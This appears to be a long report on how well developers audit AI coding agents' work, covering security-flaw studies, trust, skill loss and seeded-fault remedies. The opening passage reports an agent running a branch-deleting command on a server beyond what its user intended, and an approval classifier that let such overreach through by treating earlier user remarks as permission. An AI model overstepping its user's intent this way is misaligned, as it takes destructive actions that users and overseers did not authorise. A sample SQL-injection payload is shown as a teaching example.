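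Reviewing code would not have prevented this, because the harm came from a command and did not appear in a diff. Reading an approval prompt more closely might not have been enough either. A user who has just asked for branches to be deleted expects to see a command that deletes branches, and could read it and still approve it. To object, they would have to notice that the command applied to the server and realise that this went beyond what they had meant.

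Anthropic found a similar weakness in the classifier that approves actions in auto mode. In tests, the classifier let through about nine of 52 real cases where an agent had gone further than its user intended. In most of the misses examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something the user had said earlier as permission. For example, one user had said "Clean up the PR" (pull request) without mentioning a force-push, a command that can overwrite the project's shared history.

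## Security flaws and misplaced confidence

Many security flaws are silent defects that show only when somebody attacks the program. Suppose an agent writes a page where customers look up their orders by email address, and builds the database query like this:

`"SELECT * FROM orders WHERE email = '" + email + "'"`

The page works with an ordinary address. But an attacker can type `' OR '1'='1` instead. The first quotation mark ends the address early, and the rest of the text becomes part of the command, which now selects orders where the email is blank or 1 equals 1. Because 1 always equals 1, the database returns every customer's orders. This attack is called SQL injection. Safe code sends the command and the address to the database separately, so the database never treats the address as part of the command.

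A developer who tries the page with their own address will see the right orders. To catch the flaw, they have to recognise the pattern in the code or think of what a hostile user might type.

Research on AI and security measures how often the model writes a flaw, how often the developer accepts it, and how confident the developer is that the result is secure. These measures are easy to confuse. If the model writes a flaw in 40 of 100 tasks and the developer accepts half of them, 20 flaws get into the code. If a better model writes only 20 flaws but a more trusting developer accepts 90% of them, 18 get in, so users are hardly any safer. Confidence isn't part of this calculation, but it probably affects whether the developer keeps looking for flaws.

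### The early experiments

Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, measured only what the model wrote. They prepared 89 unfinished programs in which an obvious completion could introduce a known weakness. They asked GitHub Copilot, then a new tool that suggested code as a programmer typed, for up to 25 completions of each. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. In the main part of the test, 50% of the C programs and 38% of the Python programs were vulnerable.

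Pearce and colleagues chose situations in which a flaw was likely, so 40% is probably too high for everyday code. But they checked each program for only one weakness and would have missed any others.

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) gave 47 participants, mostly students, up to two hours for a set of short tasks. They randomly assigned 33 to use an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex model and 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the web. The table shows the share of participants whose solution was secure.

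| Task | Language | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text | Python | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message | Python | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only | Python | 12% | 29% |
| Add a record to a database | JavaScript | 36% | 50% |
| Turn a number into text | C | 21% | 14% |

The assisted group did worse on four of the five tasks, but one person in the smaller group makes a difference of 7 percentage points to that group's results. Perry and colleagues adjusted for security training, student status and programming experience, and corrected for running several tests. After that, no single task showed a significant difference, and the overall difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.056).

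The published figures for unassisted participants on the database task also don't match. The text gives the share who wrote code open to SQL injection as 7%, compared with 36% of assisted participants, which would be a significant difference. The detailed breakdown of answers puts the unassisted figure at 21%, or three people instead of one, and the difference between 21% and 36% could easily be due to chance.

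Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, found a much smaller effect, if any. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping-list program in C. Half the students had suggestions from another Codex model, and their code had slightly fewer flaws per line. The researchers also tested whether AI could raise the rate of severe flaws by more than 10%. They could rule this out for functions that compiled (p = 0.04), but not quite for functions that also passed the tests (p = 0.06). Other researchers have sometimes mistaken this 10% threshold for the result. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024), for example, reports that assistance caused 10% more security bugs.

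The assisted students still produced more flaws in total, because they finished more of the work. They wrote 204 functions that compiled, with 451 severe flaws, while the unassisted students wrote 139, with 290. The number of flaws per function was about the same (2.2 and 2.1), but an auditor would have had 56% more flaws to find in the assisted students' code.

The two experiments need not conflict. The students in Sandoval's experiment mostly made mistakes in handling memory, which are easy for both people and models to make in C. Perry's task in C showed no clear harm from AI either. The gaps in Perry's experiment were larger on tasks where a secure answer required choosing a sound encryption library or knowing how attackers disguise file paths. Some participants learned about file paths by searching the web, and those with an assistant may have searched less.

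Sandoval's students also worked on one connected project, received short completions instead of whole answers, and wrote 60% of the new code themselves. Some of them came from a course on application security. The experiments also used different measures, and the number of flaws per line can stay the same while fewer people produce a fully secure answer.

### How often agents write flaws now

The models in those experiments are long out of date. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure Copilot suggestions fell from 36.5% to 27.3%. Current agents write far more of a program at once, so researchers now test them on larger tasks.

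In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) tested six recent agents on 450 tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. For each task, they removed the code around the vulnerability (a function, a file or a larger part of the project) and asked the agent to write it again from a description that didn't mention security. Hidden tests first checked whether the new code worked, then attacked the running program. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the solutions worked, but only 16.4% to 25.1% both worked and withstood the attacks.

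OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, for example, completed 89.1% of the tasks, and about 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable. When the researchers added one sentence asking for secure code, this share fell to about 47%. Two other models improved by similar amounts, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro hardly improved.

The agents wrote working, secure code in 34% of attempts where the danger was a memory error and in 24% where it was injection, but in fewer than 1% where the program could reveal private data. A careful programmer checks the length of an array as part of writing the function, but the description didn't state the policy that determines which customers may see which records. Developers who know their project well may have an advantage over the agent here, although experienced Chromium OS reviewers missed most failures to check input.

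Two other benchmarks give similar results. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports exploitable flaws in more than 70% of the working code that agents wrote. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites BaxBench, in which attackers could exploit about half of the working back ends (the server-side parts of web applications).

All these benchmarks concentrate on tasks where a serious flaw is possible, and Wu, Ge and colleagues favoured the hardest ones. Studies of code in ordinary projects find lower rates. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* also cites a study of Copilot-generated code in public GitHub projects, which found weaknesses in 29.5% of Python snippets and 24.2% of JavaScript snippets. Schreiber and Tippe analysed 7,703 files attributed to AI tools in *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (2025). *Securing AI-Generated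 Code* (2026) reports that 12.1% of these files, or possibly of the Python files alone, contained a detectable weakness.

The rates are lower partly because much everyday code never handles hostile input. In public projects, a developer has also usually accepted the code and may have fixed some flaws. A scan for known patterns would also miss many of the policy mistakes that an attack on the running program reveals.

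None of these figures shows that agents write less secure code than people. *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance* (2026) found that models used secure patterns more often than archived human code did, although the archive contained outdated practices. Models were especially prone to leaving passwords and placeholder settings in the program, while the human code more often protected passwords with old methods. The features that made model-written code recognisable, such as its structure, also made it feel finished, which could discourage a closer look.

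### Flaws copied from nearby code

An agent that adapts to a project can adopt the project's security practices, good or bad. In one of Pearce's tests, Copilot had to complete code that checks whether a website's user is a moderator, and 11 of its 22 completions contained login details written directly into the code. When the file already loaded its database password from a setting stored elsewhere, only 1 of 22 completions had this flaw.

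Sandoval and colleagues traced one bug through the assisted students' work. The program kept a reference to an item's name instead of copying the name, so it could later try to read memory that another part of the program had released. The published record lists 24 students whose finished code contained this bug. For 17 of them, it first appeared in a suggestion from the model. The other seven wrote it themselves, and the model then suggested the same bug to five of them. Four of those five accepted at least one of these suggestions.

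Agents seem to have the same tendency. In tests by Wu, Ge and colleagues, every agent produced working, secure code at least as often when it rebuilt a large part of a project as when it filled in one function. The researchers suggest that the surrounding code makes an agent more likely to reproduce the original flaw. A developer who wrote that code may have trouble noticing the copied flaw, because they once thought the original was safe.

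Other flaws come from the model's defaults. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) found nearly identical insecure templates in unrelated projects. It also found that AI-written code was concentrated in tests, documentation and routine glue code, while people still wrote most security-critical settings.

### How often developers accept flaws

In Sandoval's record, the 24 students received a total of 230 suggestions containing the bug and accepted 53, a rough acceptance rate of 23%. They may have dismissed others for reasons unrelated to the bug, so a rejection doesn't show that they noticed it. The rate also excludes students who avoided the bug altogether.

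Even a low acceptance rate offers little protection if the model keeps making the same buggy suggestion. If a developer had a 23% chance of accepting it each time, independently of the other times, the chance of accepting it at least once in ten would be about 93% (1 − 0.77¹⁰). One student received the buggy suggestion 69 times and accepted it five times.

An experimenter has to control which flaws the model writes to measure acceptance properly. *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Oh and colleagues that came close to this. Among 30 professional developers, those whose coding tool was rigged to suggest insecure code were more likely to write insecure code.

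In their own experiment, Jost and colleagues measured the combined result of what the model wrote and what developers accepted. They asked 159 developers, mostly freelancers, to build the account features of a small website in Python and to pay attention to security. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini chatbot, and a third used the paid version. The table shows how many of the 138 working solutions had each flaw.

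| Flaw | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Page can run code typed in by a user | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Another website can send requests in a user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |
| Inadequate checks on input | 83% | 90% | 78% |

The groups did not differ significantly in overall security, but the AI users scored slightly higher, the reverse of Perry's result. They did better mainly at storing passwords and building database queries, which have well-known standard solutions. Almost everyone, with or without AI, left the site open to forged requests, so here neither the developer nor the model made up for the other's omission.

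Gemini users reported adopting a median of 60% of its suggestions. The researchers saw only the submitted code, so they could not tell how many flaws Gemini had written or how many its users had corrected. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code, but people with security experience did not.

### Confidence in insecure code

On every task in Perry's experiment, participants with AI rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than participants without it did, although their solutions were usually less secure. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average security rating was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without it. Dissanayake's participants were also usually confident when they missed silent defects.

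Participants who trusted the assistant more tended to have less secure answers. On the task about opening files, average trust in the assistant was 4.0 among people with insecure solutions and 1.5 among those with secure ones. Trust may have led people to accept flawed code, but the researchers measured trust afterwards, so finding and fixing a flaw may instead have made people trust the assistant less.

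How participants used the code is better evidence that checking mattered. They had substantially changed the assistant's code in 87% of the secure solutions. On the database task, people without security experience copied 25% of the assistant's answers, compared with 7% for those with experience. On the message-signing task, however, the two groups copied about equally often.

Some developers trust a model because they can't judge its work. One of Jost's participants said they didn't know enough about security to tell whether Gemini's code was insecure. Such a developer could become more confident with every change that seems to work, without learning how well the code would withstand an attack.

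### Whether labels change the audit

If a developer's and an agent's coding styles have merged, a label could still identify the agent's code, but it is less clear that the label would help the developer find faults in it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (2024), Tang and colleagues gave 28 students faulty code from Copilot. Those who knew a model had written the code were better at checking and repairing it, but reported a heavier mental workload.

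Singh and colleagues found no such benefit in a larger experiment, described in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026). They asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision, which was labeled as either human or AI work. The label had no significant effect, but developers accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. The results may differ because Tang's students had to repair the code, which required working out what was wrong with it.

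Labelling code as AI-generated can also make people look at it longer without making them read it more closely. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants spent up to 60% longer looking at the labelled code, but their eyes moved across it in steps of about the same length, which suggests that they read it no more thoroughly. The labelled code was also highlighted and shown with its supposed prompt, which may explain some of the extra time. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not record how many the participants found.

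In *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code each, three of which contained seeded faults. Telling the engineers that the code's author had used AI did not change how secure they thought the code was or how many comments they wrote. Only 28 of 238 written responses to the labelled code mentioned AI, so some engineers may not have noticed the label. Nearly all the engineers used AI to write code themselves, so its use may also have seemed unremarkable to them.

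Participants did rate the same code as less secure, less readable and of lower quality when the label described its author as junior instead of senior. An agent with a long record of good work might benefit from its reputation in the same way, although Butler and colleagues did not test this.

When choosing between security fixes, some people prefer one they believe a person wrote. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) asked 125 students and professionals to choose between two fixes for each of four real vulnerabilities. After each choice, the researchers falsely told them that a person had written one of the fixes. Some participants switched to that fix, though most ignored the information. The switching shows a preference about authorship but doesn't show that participants could find flaws.

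Developers' accounts of their own caution may also be unreliable. In a survey of 239 practitioners by Rahman and colleagues, 44% said they would block an AI-written change if they still had doubts, compared with 19% for a human-written one. But many of Khojah's participants said they had reviewed AI-labelled code more thoroughly, and their eye movements did not support this.

None of these experiments compared how many seeded security flaws people found when code was labelled as AI-written and when it was labelled as human-written. Butler and colleagues had suitable code and a large sample, but they analysed ratings and the number of comments, not whether the comments identified the faults.

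Most of this research also observed people for a single session, and Sandoval's two-week study covered only one assignment. The research shows how many flaws developers let through at the start, not whether they let through more after months with the same agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that people may stop noticing labels when nearly every change has one, so labels might lose their effect over that time. But developers might also learn which security mistakes their agent tends to make. Schreiber and Tippe call for long-term studies that could show whether people use these tools more securely as they gain experience.

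## Whether developers lose the skill that auditing needs

A developer can look closely at an agent's change, suspect that something is wrong, and still not know enough to find the fault. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a similar problem in power stations, factories and cockpits. She argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. A failing machine is probably in an unusual state, so the person taking over needs more skill than before. But automation has also removed the routine work that kept that person in practice, so a former expert who has spent years watching may be a beginner again.

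Bainbridge thought knowledge was vulnerable because people recall it more easily when they use it often, and build it up only by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. Some people in the industry already worried that automated plants were relying on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems might need the most investment in training, because their operators would rarely have to step in.

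Developers have one advantage over these operators, which is that a pull request stays the same while they look something up, whereas a chemical process keeps changing while the operator works out what is wrong. In another of Bainbridge's ironies, a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Developers face the same difficulty when an agent writes better code than they could.

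### Loss, non-acquisition and disuse

Suppose an agent writes a loop that deletes expired orders from a list while iterating over it. In Python, deleting an item this way makes the loop skip the next one, so some expired orders remain. Three developers approve the code for different reasons. The first used to fix this problem regularly but has forgotten about it. The second has always worked with an agent and never learned about it. The third knows about it but read the loop without thinking it through.

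Only the developer who forgot has lost a skill. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, offers a notation that helps to separate these cases. K₀ is a person's ability without AI at the start of a period, K₁ is their ability without AI at the end, and

ΔK = K₁ − K₀

If ΔK is negative, the developer has lost skill. If it is positive but smaller than it would have been without AI, they have failed to learn some skill. If ΔK is zero but they catch fewer faults at work than they could, they still have the skill but aren't using it.

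Paying closer attention helps developers who have stopped using a skill they still have, but it doesn't restore a lost one. In the earlier example, where every link had a probability of 0.9, if skill loss lowered the probabilities of noticing and judging to 0.75 each, the catch rate would fall from 0.66 to 0.46. Looking at every change would then raise the catch rate only to 0.51.

### Polish endoscopists

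The most discussed field evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera. Among other things, they look for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced an AI detection tool in late 2021. The doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The tool ran only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after the tool was introduced.

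In the three months before, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations, compared with 22.4% of 648 examinations without AI in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained significant after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

However, other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but the researchers had no record of how long they spent looking. The mix of patients may also have changed in ways that age and sex do not capture.

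Chance could explain part of the fall too. The highest detection rate at any centre, 39.7%, fell by 12 points, and unusually high rates are often partly due to luck and later fall back towards the average. The five female doctors' rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be chance.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also objects that two related measures did not significantly decline. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, but the drop narrowly missed significance, so this result is weak evidence that skill survived. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06, but these are usually larger and easier to see, so doctors might keep finding them even if they got worse at finding small ones.

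The Polish doctors' detection rate with AI was also unexpectedly low. They found adenomas in only 25.3% of these examinations, less often than before they had the tool. In an analysis of 20 randomised trials cited by Budzyń and colleagues, AI raised the detection rate by an average of 8.1 points. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less careful even with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline.

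If the decline is real, the doctors seem more likely to have applied their skill less carefully than to have lost it. They still performed 648 examinations without AI in three months, more than 80% of the earlier number. Three months also seems too short to forget a skill built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused when working without it. A developer whose team uses an AI reviewer could likewise become less careful with changes that the AI doesn't review.

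### Airline pilots

Pilots have worked with automation for much longer than developers have worked with coding agents. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 hours of flying, in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic controls off. None practised navigating by radio beacon without the flight computer, although all had trained to do it.

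Most of the 16 pilots still controlled the aircraft well by hand, but they had more trouble navigating. Without the flight computer, seven misjudged the point at which they should abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Only one completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. Most could still operate the beacon equipment, but they failed to check the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

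Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that would have warned the pilots.

| Failure | Mentioned a problem | Compared other instruments | Diagnosed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged behind | 100% | 69% | 81% |
| Heading indicator gave the wrong direction | 94% | 63% | 56% |
| All airspeed readings were false | 100% | 94% | 94% |

The pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but they were less reliable at working out what it was and responding in time. Three-quarters followed the faulty altimeter until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. An auditor with the same weakness would notice a suspicious line of code but accept a wrong explanation for it.

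The experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because nobody had given them the same test before they began using automation. Those who reported practising with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others. Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who stop following what the automation is doing let their own skills decay. But distraction during the test could also have caused the errors directly.

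A larger study, *Flying the Needles* (2016), found more erosion in manual control. In it, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did. Casner and colleagues counted only deviations large enough to matter in operation, so they may have missed smaller losses of precision. Automation isn't the only reason long-haul pilots get less practice, since they also make fewer flights per month.

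Pilots may not notice when their skills decline. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots performed five basic manoeuvres without automation. The pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but their performance on every manoeuvre fell below the standard required for a US airline pilot's certificate.

Office workers can forget routine tasks as well. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026) describes research by Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants who had used an automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they found they had forgotten how to do several parts of their job. This seems a clearer case of skill loss than the Polish study, because the accountants had left the work to a machine for years.

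### Learning a new library with an assistant

There is better experimental evidence that AI can keep programmers from learning something new. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to work with or without an AI assistant. All used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks: printing a message every second while other functions ran, and retrieving records and handling the missing ones. Everyone could search the web, and half could also ask an assistant that could see their code and write the full solution.

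Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. According to Anthropic's summary, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points, so the rounded averages slightly overstate it. The gap is still fairly large, at 0.74 standard deviations, and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference was not statistically significant.

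The gap was largest on debugging questions, which asked participants to identify and diagnose errors, and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, but they offer a plausible explanation. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for the typical AI user. Many of the errors in the group without AI came from misunderstanding Trio, so participants learned what the quiz later tested by fixing them.

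Some AI users learned much more than others. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of their work and sorted them into six groups.

| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
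| Had it write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then left all the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Relied on it to find and fix errors | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

Participants who asked questions to understand the code scored about as well as those without AI, or better. Retyping the assistant's code instead of pasting it made no notable difference. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked about concepts may have been more curious or capable programmers to begin with. Anthropic says that this part of the study does not establish cause and effect.

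A trial in schools provides stronger evidence that the kind of help matters. Fan describes an experiment in which Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned about a thousand mathematics students to an ordinary AI tutor, a tutor that gave hints instead of solutions, or no AI. The ordinary tutor raised practice scores by 48%, but its users then scored 17% lower than the group without AI on an unaided exam. Students who got hints did even better in practice and had no detectable disadvantage on the exam. AI doesn't always hinder learning, however. In another trial, with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later.

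Participants took Shen and Tamkin's quiz immediately after a session of about an hour. They were paid a flat fee and told to work fast, and people who needed Trio for their jobs might have tried harder to learn it. Participants used a chat assistant rather than an agent, and Shen and Tamkin expect agents to do more harm because people do less of the work themselves.

The study is also relevant to experienced developers. More than half of the participants had at least seven years of coding experience, although Anthropic describes the group as mostly junior, and people without AI scored higher at every level of experience. Even experts are beginners with a new library, and over months with an agent, their projects may come to depend on many libraries that they have never learned to use. They would find it hard to audit those parts of the code even if they had lost none of their old skill.

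### Whether reviewing keeps skill alive

Developers who write less code may review more of it. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Medappa, 2025) compared open-source projects before and after GitHub Copilot became available. Afterwards, the projects' core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less of their own. If reading code is a separate skill from writing it, these developers may have gotten more practice at auditing.

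The small gap on code-reading questions in Shen and Tamkin's experiment fits this idea, since both groups had code to read. But *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) found that people learned less about the code by reviewing an agent's work than by writing it themselves. In that study, 54 computer science students built a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their files, and others had a chatbot that offered only short, generic examples.

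 The chatbot users therefore had to write or adapt the code themselves.

The agent users built more accurate games in less time. But when all the students answered questions about their own code, the agent users scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower. They could inspect every edit and read the agent's summaries, but many put in little effort, and those who pasted in the instructions or accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. When the students later had to add features without the agent, the agent users did slightly better overall because they started with better code. After the researchers adjusted for the accuracy of the first version, the agent users did worse than the other students.

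These results concern how well students knew one program, not their general skill. The students also answered mostly from memory, whereas an auditor can reopen the file. The agent users' disadvantage did not persist on one of the four kinds of question, which showed students a piece of their code and asked how the website would behave if that code changed. Answering this is closer to auditing than remembering which functions the code contains.

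Students who scored higher on a web programming test beforehand understood their code better, whichever tool they used. With the agent, however, novices submitted games as accurate as those of stronger programmers, so a manager who saw only the finished games could not have told which students were able to audit them.

In logs of professional work covering two years, Sergeyuk and colleagues found no significant change in how often AI users debugged code, while debugging declined among people who did not use AI. By this measure, AI users were still getting practice. But the logs don't show how well they debugged or how much of the work they left to the AI. They may also have kept debugging because the AI's code gave them more to fix.

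Reviewing code has a weakness as practice, because reviewers often don't learn whether they were right. A programmer who writes a faulty loop may see it fail within a minute, but a reviewer who approves it may not hear about the fault for months, or ever, if somebody else fixes it. If Bainbridge was right that people need feedback to build knowledge, a developer could review thousands of changes without getting much better at finding silent defects.

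### What developers report

Many developers believe AI is eroding skills. In the survey for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026), 64.2% of practitioners named skill degradation as a challenge of AI-assisted development, and the same share named reduced understanding of the generated code. One said that hands-on problem-solving was declining as team members relied more on AI. Another had used AI to build a project with unfamiliar technology and could check what the project did but not its code. This practitioner had never acquired the skill, rather than losing it.

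Other respondents reported benefits. When asked an open question about what had improved, 25 people mentioned understanding code and 18 mentioned debugging. These gains may depend on having the AI available, since an assistant's explanations can help someone understand code without making them better at reading it alone.

404 Media's *Software Developers Say AI Is Rotting Their Brains* reports stronger complaints, including one developer's remark that "It's making me dumber for sure." The developers spoke anonymously, many for fear of their employers, and the article focuses on people disillusioned with AI. It shows that some developers feel they are losing skill, but not how common this is or whether they are right. The overconfident pilots are a reason to doubt self-assessments in general, including those of developers who think they have kept their skills.

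### What nobody has measured

No published study appears to have tested how well experienced programmers debug or review code unaided before and after months of working with agents. Fan finds the same gap in research on AI and skill generally. Companies have records of millions of conversations with AI but don't test what the users can do alone. Experiments that do test this have involved about a thousand people at most.

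Programming contests come closer, because they rank people by results. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, searched Codeforces practice records for signs of AI use, such as more correct first attempts and fewer quick retries. Among newer programmers who reached a major collegiate contest that prohibits AI, those whose practice had shifted more towards this pattern tended to perform better without AI. Yao suggests that the qualifying rounds had filtered out people who used AI instead of learning, leaving those who used it to learn. The result therefore doesn't show that AI helps the average programmer. The signs of AI use are also hard to interpret, because someone who was improving without AI would need fewer attempts too.

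A direct test would ask developers to find faults planted in unfamiliar code, before they started using an agent and again at intervals, and compare them with similar developers who kept writing most of their own code. To tell whether developers had lost the skill or just stopped using it, the researchers could offer some participants a large bonus for each fault found. If the bonus led them to find as large a share of the faults as they had at the start, they had kept the skill.

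People can perform worse without AI because they are less motivated, even if they haven't forgotten how to do the task. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) found that people who had used AI did worse once they no longer had it and were more likely to give up. The tasks included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension, which participants are unlikely to have forgotten how to do during an experiment. A developer used to instant answers might similarly give up on a difficult bug they could still find.

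Researchers would also have to make sure that participants worked unaided. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did despite a warning. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. Preventing AI use would be much harder in a study lasting months.

### Whether design judgement makes up for it

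Some loss of skill may be harmless or even worthwhile. In a letter about the Polish study, also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe "skill reallocation", in which people practise part of a job less once a tool reliably takes it over, and give more attention to the rest. They consider this unsafe only if institutions fail to preserve the abilities people need when the tool is missing or wrong. Replying to this and other letters, three of the study's researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for better trials.

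For developers, the equivalent would be forgetting some syntax while getting better at design. An auditor can look up a function's name, but has to judge whether two parts of a system should share a database. Shen and Tamkin also expect remembering syntax to matter less as AI improves. If agents make fewer small slips and more logic errors, a developer with better design judgement could catch more of the remaining faults.

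There is little evidence that developers make this trade. Aggarwal and Ghalaty's reviewers said they spent more time on design, but nobody tested whether their judgement improved. In *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, engineers' ratings of how they spent their time shifted towards checking code and away from a group of activities that included design. The core developers Xu and Medappa studied also had more reviewing to do, which would have taken up some of any time they saved.

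Pilots' experience also suggests that having more time for higher-level work does not ensure that people stay good at it. Cockpit automation was supposed to free pilots to follow the progress of the flight, but Casner's pilots did this badly when they flew without it.

Design judgement also can't replace detailed knowledge in every audit. A developer may rightly put all the refund calculations in one module and still approve a line there that ignores refunds. To catch the mistake, they have to read the line and know what it does.

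## Ways to restore an independent check

A remedy helps only if it fixes the part of the audit that has failed. Reading more slowly won't help a developer who shares the agent's misreading of a contract, and a more expert reviewer won't help if nobody opens the faulty file. Many of the experiments behind these remedies used X-ray images, letters on a screen or cockpit displays, so applying their results to code involves some guesswork.

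### Seeded faults

Airports plant fake threats to keep baggage screeners attentive. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that airports also use the results to measure performance. At many airports, EU rules require screeners to retrain and pass a test before they resume work if they find too few planted threats.

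At one European airport, screeners found 88% of the planted threats. They might find a smaller share of real threats, because planted ones can look artificial. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the planted images, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene. Similarly, a seeded fault that looks planted would make a developer seem more attentive than they are.

In experiments, planted targets have helped people find real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students looked for a letter T in 250 displays, a tenth of which contained one. They found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 test displays and revealed the answer after each. For about half of the students, the test displays all contained a T and were scattered among the real displays. The other students saw the test displays in a single block, and half of them contained a T. Both groups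 improved and still raised very few false alarms. In a later experiment with two possible targets, the share of targets found rose from 68% to 76%.

The benefit was narrow, however. When every planted target was the same letter, people got no better at finding the other letter. Eye tracking showed that they looked first at items resembling the usual planted target, but did not inspect more of each display. A team that plants only reversed conditions may therefore train its developers to find only that kind of bug.

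Chen and Howe (2016) got a less encouraging result in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. They compared planted targets with the system used in Australian breast screening, where two people read every image and a third settles disagreements. Planting raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With realistic stimuli, people found more real targets with planting but also raised more false alarms, and their sensitivity (d′) was about the same under both systems. Planting seems to have lowered their threshold for reporting a target, so it would mainly help a developer who has stopped objecting because faults are rare. Each experiment had only seven pairs of initial readers, so it could have missed a modest gain in sensitivity.

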